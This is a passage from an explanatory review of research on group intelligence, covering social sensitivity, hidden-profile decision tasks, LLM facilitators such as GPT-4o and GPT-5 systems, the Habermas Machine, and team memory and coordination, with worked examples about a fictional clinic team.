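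Pairs who were better at recognising emotions had higher c scores. The standardised coefficient was 0.39 when the researchers controlled only for gender and speaking turns, and 0.22 when they also controlled for intelligence, confidence, working memory and personality. Intelligence (0.33) and confidence (0.32) were stronger predictors. Emotion test scores therefore partly reflect general ability, but they also predict c scores beyond what general ability predicts, and not only because of vocabulary. This is better evidence than another study with the Eyes test would provide, although pairs of students solving puzzles are a narrow sample of group work.

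Neither test measures the part of theory of mind that concerns what other people know. Someone could name every expression correctly and still forget that another group member hasn't seen the budget.

### The share of women

Woolley and colleagues attributed the gender finding largely to social sensitivity. Women in their sample scored higher on the Eyes test than men, and groups with higher Eyes scores did better. If that is the whole explanation, replacing a man with an equally sensitive woman shouldn't change a group's results. Statistical tests of whether the share of women affected group performance through social sensitivity gave borderline results in 2010 and again in Engel's online groups. Riedl and colleagues also found this indirect effect in their much larger pooled dataset.

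Studies outside that programme have found mixed results on gender. In Weidmann and Deming's sample, women averaged 18.7 on a 26-question version of the Eyes test and men 18.0, a difference that could be due to chance, and women were no more likely than men to be team players. Blanchard and colleagues found that pairs with more women were better at recognising emotions, which was associated with higher c scores. But after allowing for this and the other predictors, pairs of women scored about half a standard deviation lower on c than pairs of men. Mixed pairs did not differ significantly from pairs of men.

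Blanchard's team suggest that their tasks drew on numerical and abstract reasoning, in which some earlier studies found a small male advantage. The link between gender and c therefore probably depends on which tasks the battery includes. An employer who wants a socially skilled team would do better to measure social skill directly than to infer it from the number of women.

### Equal turns when one member knows more

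Giving everyone equal time to speak can be wasteful. In the earlier example, Ana was right 90% of the time and Ben and Carla each 60%, and the group did best by following Ana. If all three know this, long speeches from Ben and Carla add little.

Some of the Sydney data fit this. Equal speaking turns did not predict c. The researchers also sorted the pairs into three types, and the 33 pairs of one type did much better together than their members' individual scores suggested. These pairs shared their turns less equally than the 57 low-scoring pairs. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the more knowledgeable partner took the lead, but they did not show that the partner who talked more was the more able one. Their measure of inequality also rises with the total amount of talk, so the successful pairs may just have discussed the problems more.

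The case for equal speaking turns is stronger when nobody knows who the expert is, or when each member holds different facts. Members can also have equal turns without having equal votes. For example, a group could hear briefly from everyone and then let one member lead if what that person said was convincing.

It is also unclear whether equal participation causes groups to perform better. If one member stops trying, turns become unequal and the group's results suffer, but making that member speak more won't necessarily restore their effort. None of these studies randomly assigned groups to divide speaking time equally. The next section covers experiments in which an AI prompts quiet members to speak.

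### Working with a chatbot as a social skill

People who use a chatbot have to judge what information it already has and what they need to add. Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, asked whether some people are better at this than others. They analysed ChatBench, a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a randomly assigned AI model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Participants earned ten cents for each correct answer.

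People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right. GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty and people's ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and working with Llama by 16. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

They call these gains synergy, but they measure them against the person working alone. Someone who copied every answer from GPT-4o would have gained 15.5 points without contributing anything. Copying every answer from Llama would have lowered their score by 16.5 points, so Llama's users must have been selective. If people's and models' errors were independent, a pair that always chose the right answer when either of them had it would score about 73% with Llama and 87% with GPT-4o. The estimated gains imply that the real pairs scored roughly 72% and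 80%, so choosing well between the person's answer and the model's could in principle account for all of the gains.

Riedl and Weidmann therefore also looked at questions that both the person and the AI would probably have got wrong alone. On these questions, pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by always deferring to whichever partner was more likely to be right. People with strong collaborative ability even beat the "truth wins" benchmark by 7 points, though the estimate ranges from 0.2 to 13.5. This is modest evidence that some conversations produced right answers that neither partner would have found alone. For example, a user might notice a mistake in the model's working and ask it to redo that step.

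#### Two abilities

The statistical model gives each person one ability for working alone and another for working with AI. Each question likewise has one difficulty for people alone and another for people with AI. In both cases:

chance of a right answer = 1 / (1 + *e*^(difficulty − ability))

Here *e* is a constant, about 2.718. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%, and when ability is one unit higher, it is 73%. Suppose Ana's solo ability is 1 and Ben's is 0, but both have an ability of 1.5 when working with AI. On a question whose difficulty is 0 with or without AI, Ana's chance rises from 73% to 82% and Ben's from 50% to 82%.

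Riedl and Weidmann found that a model with separate solo and collaborative abilities for each person predicted answers clearly better than a model with one ability. The two abilities had a correlation of .34, so the best solo performers did not always do best with AI. But most people gave only three solo answers. Among those who gave six, whose solo ability could be measured better, the correlation was .64. The two abilities still look partly separate, but less so than the .34 correlation suggests.

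People also performed more alike with AI. The variance in ability was 59% lower than without it, so the typical distance between people shrank by about 35%. Solo ability mattered roughly half as much when people had AI. Collaborative ability mattered more on questions that the AI tended to get right, perhaps because skilled users were better at drawing out a good answer and recognising it.

#### Reading what the AI knows

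To measure theory of mind, Riedl and Weidmann had language models rate each user's messages for signs that the user was considering what the AI knew. For example, a user might point out that the AI can't see a diagram and then describe it. People with higher ratings did better when working with AI, but the ratings had no clear link to how well people did alone.

The difference between the two links was 0.65, but its range (0.02 to 1.26) only just excluded zero. The estimate for solo work was positive but uncertain, so the data don't show that theory of mind has no connection with solo performance. A narrower definition of theory of mind gave a clearer difference.

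The same person also got better replies from the AI on questions where their messages showed more theory of mind than usual. A fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain this difference. But the theory-of-mind ratings were based on those same messages, and a clear, complete message gets a better reply whether or not its author was thinking about what the AI knows. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length, complexity and spelling, but acknowledge that they can't establish cause and effect. The ratings are also hard to check. When people rated a sample of 120 conversations, the reliability of a single person's ratings was only .13, where 1 is perfect agreement.

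This skill may differ from the one that helped Weidmann and Deming's teams. Their team players seem to have encouraged others to work harder, whereas these users were telling a machine what it needed to know. No one in the ChatBench study took the Eyes test or worked in a human team, so the study can't show whether the same people work well with both humans and AI.

#### Advice without conversation

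Riedl and Weidmann applied similar methods to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's recommendation and an explanation but couldn't reply. People did better when the AI was right, but on every question it got wrong, they did worse than people working alone. They achieved only 21% to 38% of the gain available from always choosing correctly between their own judgement and the AI's. In ChatBench, by contrast, people improved even on questions the AI couldn't solve alone.

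Conversation may explain this contrast, since a user who can ask questions may discover a mistake. But the experiments also used different AIs and different tasks (judging the sentiment of texts and answering questions from a law school admission test). A model that usually fails a question may also get it right when a user rephrases it, which can't happen with a fixed recommendation. An experiment that randomly assigned whether people could reply to the AI would be a fairer test.

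Both ChatBench models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, a user can do no better than copy its answers, and collaborative ability will matter mainly for deciding when to trust it. Multiple-choice questions also leave out much of what makes real collaboration hard, such as working out what the problem is.

### AI teammates that people don't recognise

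People adjust their behaviour to their teammates, so an AI could change a team even if it contributes no useful facts. In *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, Yan, Han and colleagues (2025) placed AI agents in three-person text chats without telling the 905 participants. Each team had ten minutes to rank items for surviving a winter crash, discuss a self-driving car's moral dilemma or invent a film plot. Some teams were all human, while others included one or two agents instructed to be either supportive or contrarian.

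Participants labelled an AI teammate as AI 31% of the time and a human teammate as AI 28% of the time, so they could barely tell the two apart.

A contrarian AI agent in a team with two people lowered psychological safety (the feeling that it is safe to speak up or admit a mistake) by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. It also lowered raters' scores for discussion quality. A supportive agent raised those scores but had no clear effect on psychological safety. These results held after accounting for how well participants could spot the AI.

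In most conditions, the agents made no significant difference to how much individuals improved between their first attempt and a second one after the chat. But in the survival task, people who had worked with one other person and a contrarian agent improved more than people in all-human teams. A teammate who questions a bad ranking may be useful even when they are unpleasant to work with.

The study provides less evidence about how people treat each other. Raters scored the whole conversation, including the agents' contributions, so a cheerful agent could raise the score even if the people behaved as before. The questions on psychological safety asked about the team as a whole, including the AI. The researchers compared the agents' language with the participants', but did not report whether people became kinder or harsher towards each other.

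Yan and colleagues cite earlier research in which people who suspected that AI had written a message were less satisfied, even though communication had improved. If that reaction is common, undisclosed AI could damage trust even between colleagues who aren't using it, because participants in this experiment often mistook people for machines.

### Does regular AI use change social skill?

There is very little evidence on whether using AI regularly makes people better or worse at working with each other. Yan's participants chatted for ten minutes, and ChatBench users answered a dozen or so questions. Neither study followed people afterwards or tested them in human teams before and after a period of AI use.

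Using chatbots could plausibly raise or lower people's social sensitivity. Explaining a problem to a chatbot might teach people to notice what a colleague hasn't been told. But a chatbot doesn't get bored or hurt as a colleague does, so its users get no practice at noticing those reactions, and people who take their questions to it may spend less time talking to colleagues.

Weidmann and Deming's method could help test whether using an AI assistant changes how much a person contributes to human teams. Researchers could measure how much each person raises the results of several human teams, randomly give half of them an AI assistant for some months, and then measure everyone again in new teams. The study would need far more than 255 people, because the team-player index is too imprecise to detect small changes in individuals.

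## Bringing together information that members hold separately

Social skill and equal speaking time don't help a group much if members never mention the facts most relevant to the decision. Psychologists study this failure with the hidden profile, a group task in which members can find the best option only by sharing facts that each of them alone knows.

### How every member can be wrong at once

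Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are choosing between two sites for a clinic. There are eleven relevant facts, all equally important. Seven favour Northgate and four favour Southbank, but the three don't all know the same ones:

| Who knows it | Facts for Northgate | Facts for Southbank |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | Low rent | Free parking, new building, quiet street, pharmacy next door |
| Only Ana | Bus station opposite, no rival clinic nearby | |
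| Only Ben | Room to expand, step-free entrance | |
| Only Carla | Many elderly residents, short ambulance route | |

Suppose a group of three is choosing between two options, Northgate and Southbank. Each member knows the same four facts in favor of Southbank but only three of the seven in favor of Northgate, so all three arrive preferring Southbank. If they share everything they know, Northgate wins by seven facts to four. The numbers come from an example in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985), which reported the experiment that started this line of research.

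The methods that work for crowds fail here, so the group has to talk. Everyone would vote for the wrong site because they all have the same four misleading facts. Giving more weight to confident members' votes doesn't help either, as *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* shows with a similar example about a criminal suspect.

### How often groups find the answer

Stasser and Titus asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, while each rival had four of each. In some groups, every member read all the points. In others, each member read all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, a different two for each person. Stasser and Titus also divided the rivals' bad points among the members of these groups.

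When every member had read all the information, 83% of 18 groups chose candidate A. When the information was divided among members, only 18% of 38 groups did, although the members of each group together knew all of A's good points. The seven of these groups that chose A all included at least two people who already preferred A. Where members' information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% after it.

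The students had to hand back their descriptions before talking, so forgetting may explain some of this, but not all. Groups in the recent experiments described below did badly even though they could reread their facts throughout. Payment doesn't solve the problem either. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, paid people for choosing the best candidate, groups chose that candidate less often than they would have by guessing.

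Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies in a 2012 meta-analysis. Groups whose information was divided among members were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had every fact, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports two correlations from the same meta-analysis. The quality of a group's decision correlated .56 with the amount of members' unique information the group pooled, but only .25 with how much the discussion concentrated on unique information. Pooling more of this information therefore seems to matter more than spending a larger share of the discussion on it, though groups that pool more may also be more careful in other ways.

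### Repetition, early preferences and discounting

Shared facts are more likely to come up because more people can mention them. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only Ana knows then has a 40% chance of coming up, while one that all three know has a 78% chance (1 − 0.6³). On average, the group would hear about 3.2 facts for Northgate and 3.1 for Southbank, so the two would look about equal even though seven facts support Northgate and only four support Southbank. If members are also more likely to mention facts that support their favourite, say a 50% chance compared with 30% for other facts, the group would hear about 2.5 facts for Northgate and 3.5 for Southbank.

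A larger group can make this worse. With five members, a shared fact would come up 92% of the time and a unique one still only 40%. Repetition adds to the imbalance. When Ana mentions the free parking, Ben and Carla can confirm it, which makes it seem more accurate and relevant than what only Ana knows about the bus station, which nobody else can confirm. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* describes how people fail to correct for having heard the same thing several times.

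But Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2011), in *Process gains in group decision making*, argue that the harm comes from pooling too little information, not from favouring shared facts. In the clinic example, if each member had a 90% chance of mentioning each fact they knew, the group would hear about 6.4 facts for Northgate and 4 for Southbank. Shared facts would still come up more often, but Northgate's lead would be clear.

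Many discussions end before that point because members begin by saying which option they prefer. If Ana, Ben and Carla all say "Southbank", they seem to have nothing left to discuss. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which some groups had to exchange facts before preferences and others had to state preferences first. Of the groups that started with facts, 40% found the best option, compared with 7% of those that started with preferences.

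Even a group that shares everything can fail, because people find fault with facts that contradict a choice they have already made. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt (2003) found this when people read the record of a fictional discussion containing every relevant fact. Faulmüller, Kerschreiter and colleagues (2010), in *Beyond group-level explanations for the failure of groups to solve hidden profiles*, then removed the discussion. They gave each person one of three lists of facts about candidates for a professorship and asked for a first choice, which was nearly always wrong. After receiving the other two lists, only 25% chose the right candidate. Among people who received all three lists at once, and so had no early preference to defend, 78% did.

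Each condition had fewer than 20 people, but the gap is too large to put down to chance. Real groups of three did even worse, with one success in 15. If each member had a 25% chance of seeing the answer, and anyone who saw it could always convince the other two, 58% of groups would succeed (1 − 0.75³). Discounting alone would make the other 42% fail, so the additional failures in this study must have arisen in conversation.

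### A facilitator that got people to share

An LLM facilitator can keep track of who has spoken and what they have said, which is tiring for a person in a fast text chat. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues tested one with 1,475 people in 281 groups (*Bringing Everyone to the Table*, 2026). The five decision-makers in each group had ten minutes to choose which of three fictional cities should host a sporting event.

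The researchers scored each city as the number of favourable facts minus the number of unfavourable ones. On all 30 facts, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each member saw only about half of the facts, and on those Myloria always scored 3 and Eldoron 1 or 2. All five members therefore had reason to favour Myloria at first, even though Eldoron was the right choice.

Some groups had no help, and some saw an opening message asking them to share what they knew. Others had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or OpenAI's GPT-4o. Both had the same instructions to make sure everyone was heard and to keep a tally of pros and cons. Neither had any facts about the cities. GPT-4o posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it.

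Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more facts on average than groups without help, while the opening message and the human facilitator had no clear effect. One reason may be that GPT-4o addressed particular members more often. It did so in 68% of its messages, compared with 25% for the human facilitators, who were ordinary participants without training for the role.

The extra facts did not produce better decisions:

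| Help | Every member added a new fact | Chose the best city | Would have chosen it by tallying the facts they mentioned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 31% | 60% |
| Opening message | 44% | 21% | 48% |
| Human facilitator | 47% | 30% | 47% |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 23% | 63% |

The differences in the last two columns could be due to chance. But in all four conditions, far more groups had enough facts in the chat to pick Eldoron than picked it. Facts about Myloria also predicted a group's choice nearly twice as strongly as facts about Eldoron. We would expect both patterns if members discounted facts that contradicted their first preference. *Does information sharing always improve team decision making?* (2016) similarly concluded that in product development, it matters whether people use information, not whether they share it.

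The result is also evidence against a large benefit from GPT-4o. With 70 groups in each condition, the data are compatible with anything from a 23-percentage-point drop in the success rate to a rise of about 6 points.

### A facilitator that decides when to speak

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found such a gain with a different system. In the study, 138 groups of three had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate was rated average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The best candidate was rated exceptional on the most attributes. All members of a group saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not.

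The facilitator could summarise the discussion, nudge a quiet member or play devil's advocate, which means arguing against an emerging consensus to test it. It chose between them as follows:

1. Every ten seconds, the system checks the chat for new messages.
2. If it finds one, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how helpful it would be at that moment.
3. If the highest score is above 70, GPT-5 writes that intervention, in under 75 words.
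4. Before posting, the system checks the chat again. If somebody has written in the meantime, it discards the message and starts over.

The instructions for scoring include these cues:

| Intervention | What raises its score | What lowers its score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Summary | Several topics at once, repeated points, someone asking what the group has covered | A recent summary, a single well-understood topic |
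| Nudge | One or two people dominating, a member silent for eight to ten messages, a member who has named no specific attribute | Everyone has recently said something substantial |
| Objection | Quick agreement without anyone exploring alternatives | Members already disagree, or nobody has proposed anything yet |

For example, suppose Ana and Ben quickly agree on a candidate while Carla says nothing. GPT-5 might score a nudge at 85, an objection at 75 and a summary at 40, so the system would invite Carla to contribute. It could challenge the agreement later if Ana and Ben still held to it.

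A third of the groups had one facilitator writing to all members, a third had a private facilitator for each member, and a third had none. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. That happened in 15 of 46 groups without a facilitator (32.6%) and in 26 of 46 (56.5%) with each kind of facilitator. With the two kinds combined, the true gain could plausibly be from about 7 to 41 percentage points.

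People liked the shared facilitator better. Some of those with a private one complained that it told each member something different.

#### More agreement, or better judgement?

The gain mixes two things, because a group could miss the target by agreeing on the wrong candidate or by not agreeing at all. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimity make it possible to separate the two:

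| | Unanimous groups (of 46) | Unanimous and right | Unanimous and wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No facilitator | 23 | 15 | 8 |
| Private facilitators | 37 | 26 | 11 |
| Shared facilitator | 38 | 26 | 12 |

The facilitators mainly helped more groups to agree, and most of the additional agreements were correct, which is useful to a hiring committee that needs a decision. But slightly more groups also agreed on the wrong candidate. Among groups that agreed, 65% were right without a facilitator and about 70% with one, so someone who knows only that a committee was unanimous should be hardly any more confident in its choice if it had a facilitator.

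What members told each other supports the same conclusion. Groups with the shared facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 privately held attributes of the best candidate, while groups without a facilitator mentioned 1.7. Groups with private facilitators mentioned 1.9, which is not clearly different from 1.7. They were still right just as often as groups with the shared facilitator.

Córdova and colleagues also worked out how many members of each group could have identified the best candidate from their own facts and the chat. Where at most one member could, unfacilitated groups chose correctly in 6 of 28 cases and facilitated groups in 25 of 56. Much of the gain from facilitation therefore came in groups that had not shared the decisive facts. In some of them, the member who already favoured the right candidate may have found it easier to persuade the others.

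### Why the two experiments disagree

Members' starting preferences probably matter a lot. In the city task, all five members' facts favoured the same wrong option, whereas in the hiring task each member's facts favoured a different candidate, one of whom was the right one. A group that begins divided has to compare reasons, and in the hiring task one member also had reason to argue for the right candidate. *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) studied 135 groups of three and found that such disagreement improves decisions. Stasser and Titus did not find this when they split members between two wrong candidates, so the benefit may depend on someone favouring the right one from the start.

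Differences in scoring may matter just as much. Alsobay and colleagues took the option that most members reported as the group's choice, and in 254 of their 281 groups all members reported the same one, so a facilitator could hardly have increased agreement. In the hiring task, only half of the unfacilitated groups were unanimous, which left facilitators plenty of room to increase it. If Córdova's groups had needed only a majority to be scored as correct, some of the split groups would have counted, and the facilitators' advantage might have been much smaller.

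Participants in the hiring task were also told how to recognise the right candidate. They had to show that they understood the rule about exceptional ratings, and each earned a $1.50 bonus if the whole group voted correctly. The people choosing a city received a flat payment and had to decide for themselves how much factors such as humidity mattered. Jarrett (2009), summarising a meta-analysis of 72 studies, reports that groups do better on problems with a correct answer than on problems that require a consensus judgement. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* suggests that merely believing a correct answer exists may make groups less likely to overlook unique facts.

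Group size may have contributed too, since five people have more to read and type in ten minutes than three do. GPT-4o's messages, which averaged 79 words, took up some of that time, and participants found GPT-4o more distracting than a human facilitator.

The interventions also differed. GPT-4o collected and tallied facts on a timer, while Córdova's system could wait for a suitable moment and challenge a premature consensus. GPT-5 is also a more capable model than GPT-4o. Córdova's shared facilitator had another advantage, because its instructions listed the attributes that only one member knew about and named that member. It did not know any candidate's ratings, but it could ask the right person about teaching or funding. A facilitator in a real meeting would seldom know who knows what (the next section discusses how groups learn this for themselves).

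The task and the scoring seem to be the most important differences, because they directly affect how the second system's groups improved. But Córdova and colleagues tested all three interventions together and did not compare them with a human facilitator or a simple reminder, so it is unknown how much the timing or the objections contributed. They also excluded 48 groups, mostly because a member never cast a final vote, which could distort the comparison if facilitation affected who stayed. Running both facilitators on both tasks, and scoring every group by both majority and unanimity, would answer most of these questions.

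### The side effects of objections and nudges

Devil's advocates had a mixed record before AI. Nicholson and colleagues cite a study in which groups that used one made better decisions but had more personal friction. In another study they cite, each member had to argue for a different candidate, which brought out more facts that only one member knew but didn't improve the decision. Nicholson's own team had more success asking groups to imagine that their choice had gone badly wrong and to explain why, which directs criticism at the plan without making anyone play the opponent.

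An AI can take the unpopular role instead, although the contrarian agents in the previous section made people feel less safe speaking up. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), by Chun-Wei Chiang, Zhuoran Lu and colleagues, tested AI objections in groups that received a recommendation from another AI. An LLM objected to either the recommendation or the majority's opinion, and in some versions members could reply.

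Having a devil's advocate object to the AI's recommendation showed some promise in helping groups judge when to follow it. People also rated the devil's advocate more highly when they could argue back. A group that consults a chatbot may therefore benefit most from having a devil's advocate challenge the chatbot's answers.

Nudges can also have unintended effects. Pranav Gupta, Young Ji Kim and colleagues tested digital prompts for online teams in *Using Digital Nudges to Enhance Collective Intelligence in Online Collaboration: Insights from Unexpected Outcomes* (2024). Some of Alsobay's participants said that being named reminded them to share more, but one felt pressured and singled out, which suggests one way a prompt can backfire. Earlier research that Córdova and colleagues cite found that private nudges are more effective than public ones, but that people find them less transparent.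 A compromise might be to tell everyone at the start that the facilitator will privately message quiet members.

### Agreement on questions without a right answer

Groups often have to settle questions of value whose answers nobody can check, such as whether to lower the voting age. Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind built a system for such questions, described in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under fair conditions can reach agreement.

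Members of a small group first write their opinions separately. An LLM then drafts several statements meant to express the group's view. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to pick a winner. The members write criticisms of the winning draft, and the system uses them to produce a revised statement. Unlike the facilitators in the hidden-profile experiments, the system writes the text that the group endorses.

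The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. For comparison, the researchers paid some participants to act as mediators and write group statements. Members preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's about 56% of the time, and rated it clearer, more informative and less biased. Their views also tended to converge. The researchers analysed the texts and found that successful statements included dissenting views while still respecting the majority. They replicated the main findings in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British population.

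A preference of 56% is modest, since 50% would mean no preference, and the mediators were ordinary participants, not professionals. Melanie Garson, an expert in conflict resolution at University College London, warned in *The Guardian* in 2024 that a minority might be too small to influence the statement even if the outcome would affect it most. She added that people get no chance to explain their feelings to each other, which is often how opponents develop some sympathy. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system does not check facts.

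That last limitation matters whenever a disagreement is partly about facts. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla use such a system to choose their clinic site. Each would write in favour of Southbank, the system would draft a clear statement saying so, and all three would endorse it. Their approval would show that the statement represents their views accurately, but Northgate would still be the better site. They would do better to list everything they know about both sites before a person or the system drafts a conclusion.

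## Shared attention, memory and division of labour

Ana, Ben and Carla can list everything they know about two clinic sites because there are only eleven facts. The staff of a whole hospital know too much to list, so they specialise and turn to each other when they need something. This works only if they know who to ask, notice the same problems at the same time and agree on how to do the job.

### Three kinds of coordination

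Transactive memory is a group's shared knowledge of who knows what. The psychologist Daniel Wegner and his colleagues introduced the idea in 1985. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (Meske, Hermanns and Brachten, 2026) describes how members learn what each person specialises in, remember this and use it to get information from the right person. For example, Ben doesn't need to understand leases if he knows that Ana does and trusts her answers.

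A group has collective attention when its members attend to the same thing at the same time. Woolley, Chow and colleagues (2022), in *Collective Attention and Collective Intelligence*, add that this attention must be undivided, so a team whose members answer emails during a meeting has less of it.

Shared mental models are members' common understanding of the task and of how they will work on it. *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork* (Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a sales team in which everyone counts the same minimum figure as success. Unlike transactive memory, which lets members know different things, a shared mental model requires them to have the same understanding.

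Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla are now opening the clinic. They all know that Ana handles the building, Ben the staff and Carla the equipment. When the X-ray machine is delayed, they meet that afternoon and discuss nothing else. But Ana assumes that the clinic will open on the announced date with whatever is ready, while Ben assumes that it will open only when everything works. Neither mentions this assumption because it seems obvious. Ana confirms Monday's appointments, and Ben tells the nurses to start a week later. The team has transactive memory and collective attention but lacks a shared mental model.

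### How each is linked to performance

Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that team performance correlated .39 with shared mental models and .29 with transactive memory. Before correction for unreliable measurement, these figures were .33 and .25. Both correlations varied widely, and the one for transactive memory could be anywhere from .07 to .51 in most settings. The original version of this analysis, by DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010), found a stronger correlation for transactive memory than for shared mental models, so the order deserves little weight.

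Correlations like these can also arise because a team's success leads its members to rate it highly. Many studies measure transactive memory with a questionnaire that asks members to rate their own team's specialisation, trust in each other's knowledge and coordination. A 2003 study of a clothing and sporting goods company is more convincing, because its measure included whether members were right about each other's expertise. Groups that scored higher also got better evaluations from outsiders. *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models* (2010) found a positive link between shared mental models and performance whichever measurement method researchers used.

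Niler, Mesmer-Magnus and colleagues (2021), in *Conditioning team cognition*, asked when transactive memory and shared mental models matter most. They used almost the same data as the 2017 analysis, so their overall correlation of .35 is not independent confirmation. The correlation was strongest in teams whose members differed in characteristics such as gender or culture (.42) and in teams that depended heavily on outsiders (.41). Their explanation is that such teams have fewer other things holding them together. Differences in members' professional backgrounds had no meaningful effect on the correlation, which is surprising, since knowing who knows what ought to matter more when people know different things.

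Diverse expertise may also make transactive memory harder to build. *Transactive memory systems in context* (2019), another meta-analysis, found that teams with more diverse information tended to have weaker transactive memory. Teams of specialists may find it hardest to learn whom to ask, even though they may benefit most from knowing.

The evidence on collective attention is thinner, partly because researchers have to infer attention from how people talk or move. Woolley and colleagues randomly assigned 146 teams to have a stable hierarchy, an unstable one or none. Members of teams with a stable hierarchy synchronised their speech more, talking in bursts separated by quiet, while members of the other teams interrupted each other more. Higher c scores were associated with synchronised speech in teams with a majority of women and with interruptions in all-male teams.

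The researchers treat both patterns as signs of collective attention. This is plausible, since people interrupt only if they are listening, but counting both as evidence makes the theory hard to refute. The experiment randomised the hierarchy, not the way people spoke, so it doesn't establish that collective attention raised the scores.

### The Gupta and Woolley framework

Pranav Gupta and Anita Woolley argue that groups have to manage memory, attention and reasoning together. *Understanding Collective Intelligence* (Woolley and Gupta, 2024) describes three systems that develop side by side and adapt to each other as conditions change. According to *Woolley and Team Explore AI's Potential for Enhancing Teams' Collective Intelligence* (DeJeu and Woolley, 2025), the memory system keeps track of members' skills, the attention system keeps track of who is working on what, and the reasoning system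 keeps members' goals aligned so that they stay willing to put in effort. The reasoning system overlaps with shared mental models but deals more with what people want than with how they do the task.

The delayed X-ray machine shows how the systems could affect each other. Everyone knows that Carla is the person to call the supplier (memory), but she is busy with a broken vaccine fridge (attention). The group agrees that the vaccines matter more this week (reasoning), so Ben makes the call. He learns how the supplier works, so the group's decision about priorities also gives the team a second person to ask.

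Researchers have tested only parts of this model, and the claim that the three systems regulate each other is still mostly a proposal. Kommol and colleagues found three factors in group test scores that match the three systems, but this shows only that the scores cluster in three sets, not that groups adjust one system when another is under strain. Gupta's 2022 dissertation, *Transactive Systems Model of Collective Intelligence*, drew partly on computer simulations, which show what would happen if people followed the programmed rules.

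Woolley (2025), in the *Journal of Organization Design*, sets out how generative AI could support each system. She distinguishes AI that helps individuals produce things, which may isolate them, from AI that helps people coordinate, which she thinks has great promise. Her article is a research agenda, and experiments have tested only loosely related uses so far:

| System | What Woolley proposes AI could do | Closest test so far |
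| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | Clarify goals and help resolve conflicting motives | The Habermas Machine helped people agree on public questions, not on a team's goals |
| Memory | Give personal help with finding knowledge and connect people whose expertise is complementary | LLM facilitators prompted members to share facts, with mixed effects on decisions |
| Attention | Direct members to priorities and coordinate work done together or at different times | A scripted voice assistant changed what teams talked about (described below) |

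Woolley's team has begun a more direct test, which was still under way in January 2025. DeJeu and Woolley describe an app for relatives and others who look after an elderly person at home. An AI agent helps them keep track of details such as medication, meals and new symptoms, so that nobody misses what another carer has noticed.

Some teams may not be able to use help from AI. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of intensive-care teams that could consult an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that treated the AI as a source of knowledge came up with more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well.

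### How an assistant's words carry over

An AI can also change how people coordinate even when nobody designed it to. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) reports two experiments on whether an AI assistant affects how people later talk to each other.

#### Customer complaints

In the first experiment, 97 people on a US campus used OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer five customer complaints, such as one about films that kept buffering. The researchers secretly instructed the model to be either warm or formal. The warm version often wrote "sorry", and the formal one often wrote "regarding". Each participant then talked face to face for about five minutes with an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The interviewer asked about the task, including what approach a real customer service team should agree on.

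People who have just discussed refunds with a chatbot will naturally use words like "refund" afterwards, so the researchers compared each thing a person said with the words that person's own assistant had used and the words the other version had used with a random participant. On average, 3.00 words per utterance matched the person's own assistant and 2.79 matched the other version (p = .0185). The result held when the researchers left out remarks that mentioned the AI.

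The difference is about one extra word in every five utterances. A regression adjusting for speaker and utterance length estimated a 16% increase, with a plausible range of 1% to 36%. The paper describes this as roughly one extra word in a typical 20-word utterance, but the raw counts imply much less.

Participants also wrote down, before and after using the AI, what strategies a team should adopt. Answers from people who had used the same version did not become detectably more alike, though the answers were short and the test was weak. There is therefore reasonable evidence that participants picked up some of the assistant's vocabulary, but little that the assistant changed how they thought about the work. Some of the carryover may also be ordinary learning, since someone who has spent the session apologising to customers may recommend apologies because they seemed to work. Participants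 were also speaking to an interviewer, not to a colleague they had to coordinate with.

#### A voice in the team's call

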